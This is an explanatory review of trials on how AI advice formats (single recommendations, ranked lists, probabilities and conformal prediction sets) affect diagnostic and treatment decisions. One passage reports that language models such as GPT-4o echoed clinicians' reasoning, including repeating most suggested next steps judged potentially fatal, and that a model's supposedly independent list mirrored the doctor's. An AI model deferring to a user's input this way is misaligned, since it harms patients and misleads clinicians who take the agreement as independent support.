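Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, trained a program to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three of them malignant. They then asked 302 people from 41 countries to diagnose lesions online. More than half were dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology trainees or general practitioners. Each test had 28 images, four for each diagnosis. Participants gave their own diagnosis, saw one kind of help and could then change their answer. There were four kinds:

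- the program's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, four for each of the seven
- the share of people in an earlier study who had chosen each diagnosis

The program's seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, a gain of 13.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 15.2). The earlier participants' answers also helped, but the probability of malignancy and the similar images did not. People took 16.5 seconds on average with the similar images and less than six with any other kind of help, and they opened fewer of the images as they went on.

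This is weaker evidence for showing alternatives than it looks, because nobody in the trial saw the top diagnosis on its own. The single probability covered only whether a lesion was malignant, so a doctor who saw a figure of 84% still had to choose among three malignant diagnoses. Tschandl and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that the help should fit the task.

The malignancy figure may also have been more useful than the accuracy score suggests, because the score treated missing a cancer and removing a harmless mole as equal errors. People who used the figure to switch between a benign and a malignant diagnosis set the dividing line below 25% on average, without being told to. They needed less evidence to diagnose cancer than a harmless mole, which makes sense because missing a cancer is usually worse than removing a mole.

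When people shown the seven probabilities changed their diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the program's top answer, especially if the program rated it much more likely than their own. People who kept a diagnosis that the program had not ranked first had usually chosen its second or third. So the lower-ranked answers rarely changed anyone's mind, but they may have reassured people who had already thought of them. That would help only if those people were right, and the researchers do not report how often they were.

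People would also have gained about as much by copying the program's top answer. That answer was right for 76.9% of the images in one of the researchers' comparisons, almost exactly the accuracy of individuals with the program's help. The researchers did clearly better than the program only by combining its probabilities with the diagnoses of several people, which gave 81.0%.

The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses and the most experienced changed 14.7%. The experts gained 13.4 points when they were unsure and nothing when they were confident, so Tschandl and colleagues suggest that a confident expert should ignore the program. But the most experienced group had only 15 people. The researchers also inferred confidence from speed, counting any answer faster than a person's own average as confident, and an expert's fast answer can still be wrong.

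In a follow-up with 155 people, the researchers altered some of the program's correct outputs so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. This turned a median gain of 9.5 points into a median loss of 6.3, and the wrong outputs misled people at every level of experience, even though they could see all seven diagnoses. But this was a harsh test, since a list can help people correct an error only if the right answer on it still looks plausible. If the researchers simply swapped the probabilities of the right and wrong diagnoses, the right one would usually have been shown as very unlikely.

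A single wrong answer lowered accuracy much more in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which is described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The whole difference from the skin trial can't be attributed to the single-answer format, because the tasks differed and the participants in the skin trial had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the program's.

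Later research on skin lesions has not isolated the effect of the format either. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024), a review that pools results from many studies, lists systems that gave doctors a percentage, the top three diagnoses or one of Tschandl and colleagues' formats. Designers cannot use an average across such different displays to choose between them.

### A sepsis program that was weakest in the hardest cases

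Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, often because blood pressure drops too low. Doctors can give fluid through a vein, or vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors also have risks, so doctors often disagree about the right combination.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a program that chooses among twelve such combinations. The program finds the 100 most similar patients in hospital records, calculates what share of them died in hospital after each treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest share. With this method, a treatment can look safer because doctors gave it to healthier patients. The researchers reduced this risk by matching patients on how ill they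 were.

They first checked the program against the records of 6,928 other patients. On a measure that combined survival with changes in severity, its recommendations did better overall than the doctors' actual decisions. But this advantage disappeared in the cases where doctors most wanted help, which were patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. In both groups the program scored slightly below the doctors. That shortfall could be due to chance, but the drop from its performance with other patients was statistically significant.

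The researchers then designed a randomised trial using six cases of this kind. In one, a previously healthy 63-year-old woman had a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53. She had already received a litre of fluid, was slightly breathless, and had faint crackles in her lungs. More fluid might raise her blood pressure but make her breathing worse, and her blood test results were not back yet.

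The trial included 228 critical care physicians in the United States, 78% of whom rated themselves experts in treating sepsis. Each handled four to six written cases, choosing among 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician handled one of the cases without advice, as a baseline.

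Five specialists had already rated every plan from 1 to 7 without seeing the program's output. A choice counted as optimal if no plan for that patient had a higher rating, and each patient had between one and four optimal plans. The ratings are a sensible standard, but they don't measure whether patients survived. The specialists had to discuss 28 of the 88 plans because their ratings were too far apart, and in some cases even the best plan scored only 5.

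| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice | Odds ratio compared with unaided work (95% interval) | *p*, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | | | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) | 0.077 |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) | 0.98 |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22) | 0.74 |

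An odds ratio above 1 means that optimal choices were more likely. None of the three formats differed significantly from unaided work. Optimal choices were significantly more likely when the tool showed the recommended treatment than when it showed options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 1.39 to 3.12, *p* = 0.002). Showing the recommended treatment also did better than showing options to consider, but not significantly (1.56, 1.04 to 2.34, *p* = 0.14). Some of these intervals lie entirely above 1 even though the result is not significant, apparently because the researchers corrected only the *p*-values for multiple comparisons.

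The one significant difference is also less secure than it looks. The researchers had registered a plan to analyse the full 1-to-7 ratings, but made the share of optimal choices their main outcome because it is easier to interpret. In the registered analysis, the advantage of showing the recommended treatment over showing options to avoid was barely significant (odds ratio 1.46, 95% interval 1.10 to 1.95, *p* = 0.049). The trial is therefore weak evidence that one answer is better than several, though it is better evidence against the researchers' expectation, based on earlier work, that less prescriptive advice would protect physicians from poor machine recommendations.

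Physicians made an optimal choice in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved if they had always followed the recommendations they saw.

### Changing a recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting it

The physicians took some account of the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues put the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and called a plan *adjacent* if it was one step from the recommendation along one axis. For example, a physician who accepted the recommended amount of fluid but added a vasopressor had chosen an adjacent plan.

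Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when unaided. They chose adjacent plans about as often with a recommendation as without one (33.2% and 33.3%). However, the share of adjacent choices fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise was not significant on its own (*p* = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was (*p* < 0.001). In the cases with poor advice, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further from the recommendation.

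For the woman with the kidney infection, physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan, with a vasopressor only if fluid did not work. The program could not have recommended that plan, because all twelve of its treatments were unconditional. Physicians generally accepted its fluid recommendations and adjusted the vasopressors.

Sivaraman and colleagues call this *advice adaptation*. They think a recommendation that clashed with a physician's plan prompted the physician to reassess the patient, then move partway towards the recommendation. Seven physicians, five of them in the recommendation group, wrote that the advice had made them think harder about a case. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Physicians in the recommendation group were also more likely to report that the program had made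 them second-guess their plan.

The researchers also conclude that physicians adapted selectively to the quality of the advice. A simpler explanation also fits the figures: physicians may just move one step towards whatever the program recommends. When the advice is good, nearly half of them are already one step away, so they would land on it and the number of adjacent choices would fall. Most start further away from poor advice, so they would land next to it and the number would rise. This pattern would appear even if nobody could tell good advice from poor. The increase in exact matches did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, which fits this explanation.

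Moving part of the way worked well here because better plans were right beside the poor recommendations on the grid. A recommendation at the wrong end of the grid could have drawn physicians away from a good plan. The trial also had only six cases, and the researchers decided to analyse adjacent choices only after they had collected the data. Adaptation plausibly explains how these physicians did better than the program, but another trial would need to include advice that was badly wrong.

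Many studies measure reliance in a way that misses partial use of advice. They would count a physician who changes a plan because of the advice, but does not adopt it exactly, as having rejected it. A screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons also makes it harder to adapt the advice, and leaves no record when a physician does.

Physicians who saw options to consider chose one of the listed plans in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% when unaided, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor lists. When the list was poor, 17.8% of physicians who saw it chose a plan on it, compared with 1.8% of unaided physicians. Lists of options to avoid had less effect overall, mostly because few physicians would have chosen those plans anyway. But when such a list wrongly included a good plan, the share of physicians choosing a listed plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

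Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the options didn't prompt the same reassessment because physicians spent their effort working out the list instead of thinking about the patient. One physician complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and six people, five of them in the group shown several options, expressed similar confusion or discomfort. That is very few of the 158 who left comments, and physicians rated all three formats as about equally usable. Nobody measured where their attention went. Another possibility is that people shown several ready-made plans are more likely to find one they can accept without changing it.

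The researchers suggest showing the recommendation first and letting physicians open further options if they want them. That might preserve the simplicity of a single answer, but physicians satisfied with a wrong answer would have little reason to open the list. The researchers also suggest marking complex cases, where the program is less reliable. Neither idea was part of the trial.

### Why the two trials seem to disagree

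The biggest difference between the two trials is how good the program was compared with the people using it. The skin program was right about 77% of the time and its unaided users about 64%, so copying its top answer would have raised their accuracy by about 13 points. The sepsis program's recommendation was optimal about 32% of the time and its unaided users' choices 47%, so copying it would have lowered their accuracy by about 15 points. The skin trial therefore mostly tested whether people would follow a program that was better than they were, while the sepsis trial tested whether they could get something useful out of one that was worse.

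Only the sepsis trial directly compared showing doctors one answer with showing them several, and that comparison was inconclusive. Its results do not contradict the skin trial's, because the skin trial had no group that saw only the top diagnosis.

The results may also differ because lists suit diagnosis better than treatment, although other trials show that a list can fail in diagnosis and that showing several options can be effective in treatment. A lesion usually has one correct diagnosis, so it makes sense to give a probability for each possibility. A patient with sepsis may have several acceptable treatments, and the best may combine two on the list.

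In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a scan and a short description, and asked them to type a diagnosis. The radiologists received either no help or one of three outputs from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model: a single diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

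Compared with no help, the list raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points (95% interval −4.0 to 9.0) and the single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8), but neither gain was statistically significant. The step-by-step reasoning raised it by 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2), significantly more than either of the others.

GPT-4's first diagnosis on the list was right in 13 of the 20 cases, and the list of five included the right diagnosis in 16. So even a radiologist who always recognised the right diagnosis could have used the list to correct only three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong. GPT-4's first diagnosis was also right slightly less often when it had to produce a list than when it gave a single diagnosis, which was right in 15 cases, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, which was right in 16. A difference of two or three cases could easily be chance,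 but it means the radiologists did not receive equally good advice.

That may account for some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the benefit was no longer significant. But this restriction also removed the cases in which the format could have made the most difference. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead.

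More worryingly, when GPT-4's top answer was wrong, radiologists shown the list gave that answer in 63% or 80% of cases, depending on whether its explanation was also wrong. Those shown a single diagnosis did so in 25% or 31%. If the format caused this difference, showing alternatives made people more likely to follow a wrong top answer, perhaps because a list suggests that other possibilities have already been considered. But the format may not be the cause, because GPT-4 made its errors on different cases in different formats, and radiologists may have made some of the same mistakes without help.

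Showing doctors several treatment options can be effective when all of them are good. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 American doctors two written cases, one about a patient with back pain who wanted more opioid tablets. In that case, an alert suggested either one anti-inflammatory drug or several similar ones. Across both cases, doctors chose an alternative to the existing plan in 44.0% of decisions when shown one alternative and 62.1% when shown more. An influential earlier experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir found the reverse: 47% chose an alternative when there was one, and 28% when there were two.

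Random choice does not explain the later result well, although longer lists do give people more chances to pick an alternative at random. In the opioid case, random choice would lead 50% of doctors to pick an alternative when shown one, 67% when shown two, 75% when shown three and 80% when shown four. The actual figures were 30.5%, 55.2%, 58.8% and 55.2%. The share rose sharply with the second alternative and barely changed with the third and fourth. Doctors may have treated all the anti-inflammatory drugs as one group and taken the second as a sign that the alert was recommending the whole group.

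This trial shows that a list can make people more willing to change their plan. It cannot show that doctors choose more accurately from a list, because Altinger and colleagues deliberately made every option reasonable. Being more willing to switch can help or harm, depending on whether the alternatives are better or worse than the existing plan. In the sepsis trial, the list always included the recommended treatment, so it contained an optimal plan at least as often as the recommendation alone did. But physicians who kept to the list would have chosen an optimal plan only 31.2% of the time, so being more willing to use it was no advantage.

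The last possible explanation is that the skin program displayed its probabilities. People could see how far ahead the top diagnosis was, and they responded to the gap. By contrast, the sepsis list could leave physicians with two conflicting plans that both seemed low-risk, and four people in that group asked for more precise numbers. But those might not have been more trustworthy. The sepsis program divided 100 similar patients among as many as twelve treatments. If only ten of them had received a particular treatment, one extra death would raise its estimated risk by 10 percentage points, so a precise display could rank one treatment above another because of a single patient.

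None of these trials varied the machine's accuracy, the task and the display of probabilities separately, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the contrast between their results. The difference in accuracy is large enough to explain most of that contrast.

### A list that changes during the consultation

The doctors in these trials received finished case descriptions. In practice, a doctor's early suspicions affect which questions they ask, and a list could help by suggesting other questions. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested this with 13 Spanish family doctors, who held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant listened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, with suggested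 questions and examinations.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it (*p* = 0.01). The doctor's first diagnosis was right in 57.0% compared with 47.8%, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.08). The clearest benefit was therefore that doctors more often listed the right diagnosis, which could then guide later tests. This can be useful in primary care, where a consultation often ends before a firm diagnosis is possible. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

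Unlike the radiologists' results, this trial includes a comparison with doctors who couldn't see the assistant's suggestions, because the assistant also produced them in the consultations without help. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if not. So doctors would have made a large share of the errors that look like overreliance anyway. The 17-point difference could be a real effect of showing the suggestion or chance (*p* = 0.09).

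The assistant's suggestions came with questions and examinations, which may explain some of the benefit attributed to the list. The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, so the comparison favoured the assistant more than one with ordinary practice would have. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Whether the doctor or the machine answers first

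Doctors who record a diagnosis before seeing the machine's have a chance to think for themselves. But if a language model is given the doctor's diagnosis, that can influence the list of diagnoses it produces.

Giving doctors a language model without a set procedure for using it had produced disappointing results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use a model with doctors who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors in that trial had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

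In a follow-up with the same cases, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to list five diagnoses in order of likelihood, then compare its reasoning with the doctor's. One group saw the model's list before answering. The other answered first, then saw the list and could revise. The first group's final scores averaged 85%. The second group averaged 75% on its initial answers and 82% on its final ones. The model alone scored 87% in the main analysis.

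The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the model's answer came first (*p* = 0.026). This is not surprising, because the model scored well above unaided doctors, and its influence leads people to follow right answers as well as wrong ones.

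Among the doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. No group revised its answers without the model, so some of this gain may have come from having a second try. The trial also had no group that saw a single diagnosis, so it cannot show whether a list of five was better than one.

When doctors answered first, the model's supposedly independent list often resembled theirs. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but it received both in the same message. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had received them and 3% where it had not. The doctor may then mistake this agreement for independent support. The FBI's second fingerprint examiner similarly confirmed a match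 that he already knew about.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in simulations with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight language models. When the models were given an expert's reasoning, which included the correct diagnosis, they were 20.4 percentage points more likely on average to list that diagnosis, partly because they repeated it. When they were given misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, they were 5.4 points less likely to list it.

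The effect varied widely between models. The misleading reasoning lowered the score of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by 29.8 points, but barely lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that clinicians had judged potentially fatal, and even Gemini 3 Pro, on its higher reasoning setting, repeated 11%. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a procedure it tested with one model will be equally safe with another.

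Lopez and colleagues told three models that the doctor was unsure, which recovered the lost accuracy and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. A more direct remedy is to give the model only the case notes and save its list before showing it the doctor's diagnosis. A few doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial did something like this by accident when they pasted in the case without their answers.

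Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult GPT-4o about six invented cases. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice given to one randomly chosen group. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model, and that the group exposed to the errors did significantly worse.

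Separating the two answers also cannot make them fully independent when both rely on evidence the doctor gathered. The Spanish assistant's only information about the patient came from the conversation. If a doctor had settled on one diagnosis early and never asked about a symptom that pointed to another, the assistant's list might have left out that other diagnosis too.

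## Prediction sets: lists of answers whose length shows uncertainty

The radiologists who saw a list of diagnoses from GPT-4 always saw five, however difficult the scan was. A prediction set, by contrast, is longer when the model's prediction is less certain. A common way to build these sets is *conformal prediction*, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the method turns an existing model's predictions into lists without trying to improve them.

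### How to build a prediction set

Suppose a program gives a probability to each possible cause of a fault in a pumping system, and its designers want lists that contain the true cause 80% of the time. They take nine past faults with known causes, which the program did not learn from, and proceed as follows:

1. They score each past fault by subtracting from one the probability that the program gave to the true cause. If it gave the true cause 96%, the score is 0.04, so low scores are good.
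2. They sort the scores and pick one as the threshold. With *n* past cases and a target rate of 1 − *α*, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8.
3. For each new fault, they score every possible cause in the same way and list those at or below the threshold.

Say the nine scores are 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.18, 0.25, 0.37, 0.52, 0.80 and 0.93. The eighth is 0.80, so the list contains every cause with a probability of at least 20%. The list then has one cause for an easy fault and three for an ambiguous one.

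| Possible cause | Easy fault | Ambiguous fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck valve | 91% (listed) | 41% (listed) |
| Leaking pipe | 5% | 30% (listed) |
| Failing pump | 3% | 22% (listed) |
| Faulty sensor | 1% | 7% |

The method works because, if the new fault is the same sort of case as the nine old ones, the score of its true cause is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. In eight of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the true cause is on the list. The program's probabilities don't need to be well calibrated. Poor probabilities usually make the lists longer, but the lists still contain the true cause at the chosen rate.

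However, the rate is an average over many cases. Lists with an 80% rate might contain the true cause for 95% of common faults but only 40% of rare ones. The rate is also an average over the different sets of past cases that the designers could have used to set the threshold. With only nine past cases, the long-run rate could easily turn out to be 65% or 92%, depending on which cases they used. With 900, it would nearly always be between 77% and 83%. A 95% rate requires at least 19 past cases. With nine, the formula sets the threshold at a tenth score, which doesn't exist, so only a list of every cause can guarantee the rate.

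The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. If the plant installs a new kind of pump that fails in new ways, the threshold no longer guarantees how often the list will include the right answer.

A prediction set can show some of what a single confidence figure leaves out. In both of the earlier cases the top answer was at 70%, but one had a runner-up at 28% and the other had thirty rivals at 1% each. With the 20% cut-off, the first case would produce a list of two. The second would produce a list of one, just like the easy fault, even though the top answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. Other versions avoid this by adding answers to the list, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, the second list would contain the top answer and 25 of its rivals. Two of the experiments below used a version of this with a penalty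 for long lists.

### Varying lists against lists of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether the varying length helps people. The three tasks were naming an everyday object after seeing a photograph for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, and saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to. In each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a prediction set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and people knew how often. The prediction sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

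People shown prediction sets were more accurate than people shown three answers on all three tasks. The averages differed by about half the typical spread between individuals (effect sizes of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7). On the emotion task, people scored 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with three answers. Prediction sets also improved accuracy compared with no help on every task, but they did not consistently make people faster.

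This is good evidence that lists of varying length are better than fixed ones, but it doesn't show much about whether to add a runner-up to a single answer, because no group saw only the top answer throughout. The benefit was largest when the prediction set contained one answer. People with the fixed list then had to pick that answer out of three, so some of the advantage probably came from leaving out alternatives when the model was confident.

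The screen also hid the model's ranking and its confidence in each answer, so someone who saw three emotions could not tell which was the model's top answer. On the emotion and name tasks, that top answer was right more often than people were with either kind of list, so people might have done better if the screen had let them copy it.

The model's accuracy shows how much alternatives could help. On the object task, for example, its top answer was wrong in 16.7% of cases. The right answer was among its next two in 11.7% of all cases, which is 70% of the errors.

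| Task | Top answer right | Right answer among the top three | Share of errors with the right answer in second or third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 70% |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 83% |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 81% |

So when the model was wrong, it had usually ranked the right answer just below its top one. But people also have to recognise the right answer. The fixed list of emotions contained it 94.4% of the time, and people who saw the list chose correctly 55.4% of the time. On the name task, the two extra answers could add at most 7.2 percentage points to the model's accuracy. By the earlier switching formula, people would lose that entire gain if they abandoned 8% of the correct top answers.

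List length seems to matter even when the lists contain the right answer equally often. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with sets that averaged 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. A difference that small could be chance, but a follow-up points the same way. Designers can set a separate threshold for each group of cases so that the lists contain the right answer equally often for all groups, which many researchers consider fair. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that this made the gains in people's accuracy more unequal between groups. The lists had to be longer for groups on which the model did badly, and the longer lists helped people less. The researchers recommend making the lists equally long for all groups instead.

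### One answer, ten answers or a prediction set

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared prediction sets with single answers. They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter of the people had no help. The others saw the model's top answer with its confidence, its top ten answers with their confidences, or a prediction set meant to contain the correct label 95% of the time. The set listed labels in order of confidence but didn't show the confidence figures. People could search all the labels if they disagreed with the display.

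The researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost to 12 of the 16 images, so these no longer resembled the images used to set the threshold, and the guarantee no longer applied. The sets grew much longer, and about 90% of those for the difficult corrupted images still contained the right label.

Overall, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with prediction sets. The results for the three displays are close because large differences in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

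| Images | Average length of the set | Accuracy with top answer | Accuracy with top ten | Accuracy with prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, difficult, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, difficult, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, difficult, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy images the top answer was always right, so extra labels could only distract people. On the difficult corrupted images the top answer was almost always wrong, and people with no help were right 52.2% of the time. The longest sets, with about 91 labels, did little to improve on that, but the other two displays made people less accurate.

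The overall figures depend heavily on how the researchers chose the images. Half of the images each person saw were difficult, meaning that the model gave the right label a probability below about 49%. On the corrupted images, prediction sets did about 19 points better than the top answer when the image was difficult and about 10 points worse when it was easy. So they would do better overall only if more than about a third of the images were difficult.

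The displays also affected whether people looked for other answers. On ordinary images, 39% of the people who saw one answer took all their labels from the display, compared with 95% of those who saw ten and 90% of those who saw a prediction set. Staying within the longer displays was often sensible, since they contained the right label more often, but it means that a list can also stop people looking further. People with one answer could see when it was obviously wrong and looked for another, whereas people with a list mostly searched within it. When people with prediction sets mislabelled an ordinary image, the right label was in the set 60% of the time.

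### Should people be allowed to leave the list?

If people choose badly when they go outside a list, a designer could require them to choose from it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,751 people labelled images. Some had to choose from the prediction set, while others were encouraged to use it but could go outside it. Those who had to use the set were more accurate.

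Requiring people to choose from the list makes sense when nearly every list contains the right answer, because leaving the list is then usually a mistake. But people will always fail when the right answer is missing, even if they knew it. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count it as harm when people who would have been right on their own fail this way, and find a trade-off between avoiding such harm and raising average accuracy. For image labels, average accuracy may be all that matters. In a control room, rejecting an operator's correct diagnosis could be disastrous, and the list might well omit the right answer in the unusual cases where an experienced operator is most useful.

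Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, reverse the order by having the person write a list first. The program then removes unlikely answers and adds likely ones that the person missed. It uses one threshold for answers on the person's list and another for all others, so the designers can separately limit how often it deletes a right answer and how often it fails to add one. The combined lists were shorter than the person's or the program's own, contained the right answer more often, or both. The researchers tested the quality of the lists, but not the decisions people would make with them. They also point out that people may change what they write once they know the program will fill the gaps, which would make new cases unlike the old ones.

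### Lists or probabilities

A program needs a probability or some other score for every answer to build a prediction set, but a plain list omits those scores. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that this leaves the best use of a prediction set underdefined. Someone who has calibrated probabilities, and knows nothing that the program doesn't, can calculate the average loss from each possible action and choose the action with the smallest loss, but a plain list doesn't include the probabilities needed for that calculation.

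In the pumping system example, the list might contain "stuck valve" and "failing pump". The crew will repair the valve anyway. Checking the pump as well costs 25 units, and missing a failing pump costs 100, so the check is worthwhile if the pump's probability is above 25%. The program could produce this same list after giving the valve 75% and the pump 20%, in which case the crew should skip the check, or after giving them 45% and 40%, in which case the crew should check the pump.

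Hullman and colleagues describe several ways in which people might use such a list:

- Someone who already suspects the valve may look only to see whether it is on the list, and never check the pump.
- Someone who treats the listed causes as equally likely will put the pump at 50% and always check it.
- Someone who wants to limit the worst possible loss will also always check, because 25 is less than 100.

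Each of these people decides correctly in one situation and wrongly in the other. Crews with accurate probabilities could decide correctly in both.

Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that the worst-case approach is the best policy for cautious people who know only the list and how often such lists contain the right answer. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) adds that acting on probabilities can work well on average when the model is reliable, but can lead to catastrophic errors when the model misjudges rare events. When a check is easy and missing the cause could be disastrous, as at Three Mile Island, it would be reasonable to treat every listed cause as a real possibility.

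The other argument for lists is that calibrated probabilities may not be available. The confidence figures from image models are often too high, and fully calibrating them takes an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. Even a calibrated figure reflects only the information the program has, so a technician who has heard the pump rattle should give the pump more than 20%. Hullman and colleagues also think that seeing several answers might help people think more broadly, although people who saw lists in Zhang and colleagues' experiment mostly chose from the list.

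People can also easily misread the rate attached to a list. Cresswell and colleagues showed people the message "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by a list of emotions. The 92% was the method's average over all comments, and the figure for that particular comment could have been much higher or lower. Hullman and colleagues note that even researchers make this mistake.

A plain list also presents weak candidates as equal to strong ones. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with several experts' answers for each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

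A screen could put a percentage beside each answer on the list. Neither Cresswell and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues showed people the same list with and without percentages, so we can't tell from their experiments how much the percentages would add. There seems little reason to hide them when a machine's fault has only a few possible causes and there is a long record of past faults. The case for a list without percentages is stronger when there are a thousand possible answers and the percentages are unreliable.

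### How long should a list be?

Designers of prediction sets usually choose a rate, such as 95%, and accept whatever length results, but there is no reason 95% should be best for the people who use the lists. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez instead tested different rates on people and dropped those that led to low accuracy. They needed much less testing because they assumed that anyone who finds the right answer in a long list would also find it in a shorter one that still contains it. Hullman and colleagues warn that a rate found by trial and error may no longer be best if the task or the users change slightly.

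Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, approach the question with a mathematical model of shopping. A customer describes what they want, an assistant recommends *n* products, and the customer picks the best. The customer's payoff is

match − *λ*ₛ log *n* − *λ*꜀ *I*,

where "match" is how well the chosen product fits, *I* is the amount of information in the customer's description, and the two *λ*s set the cost of searching the list and of describing one's wishes. A longer list makes a good match more likely but takes more effort to search. A fuller description allows a shorter list.

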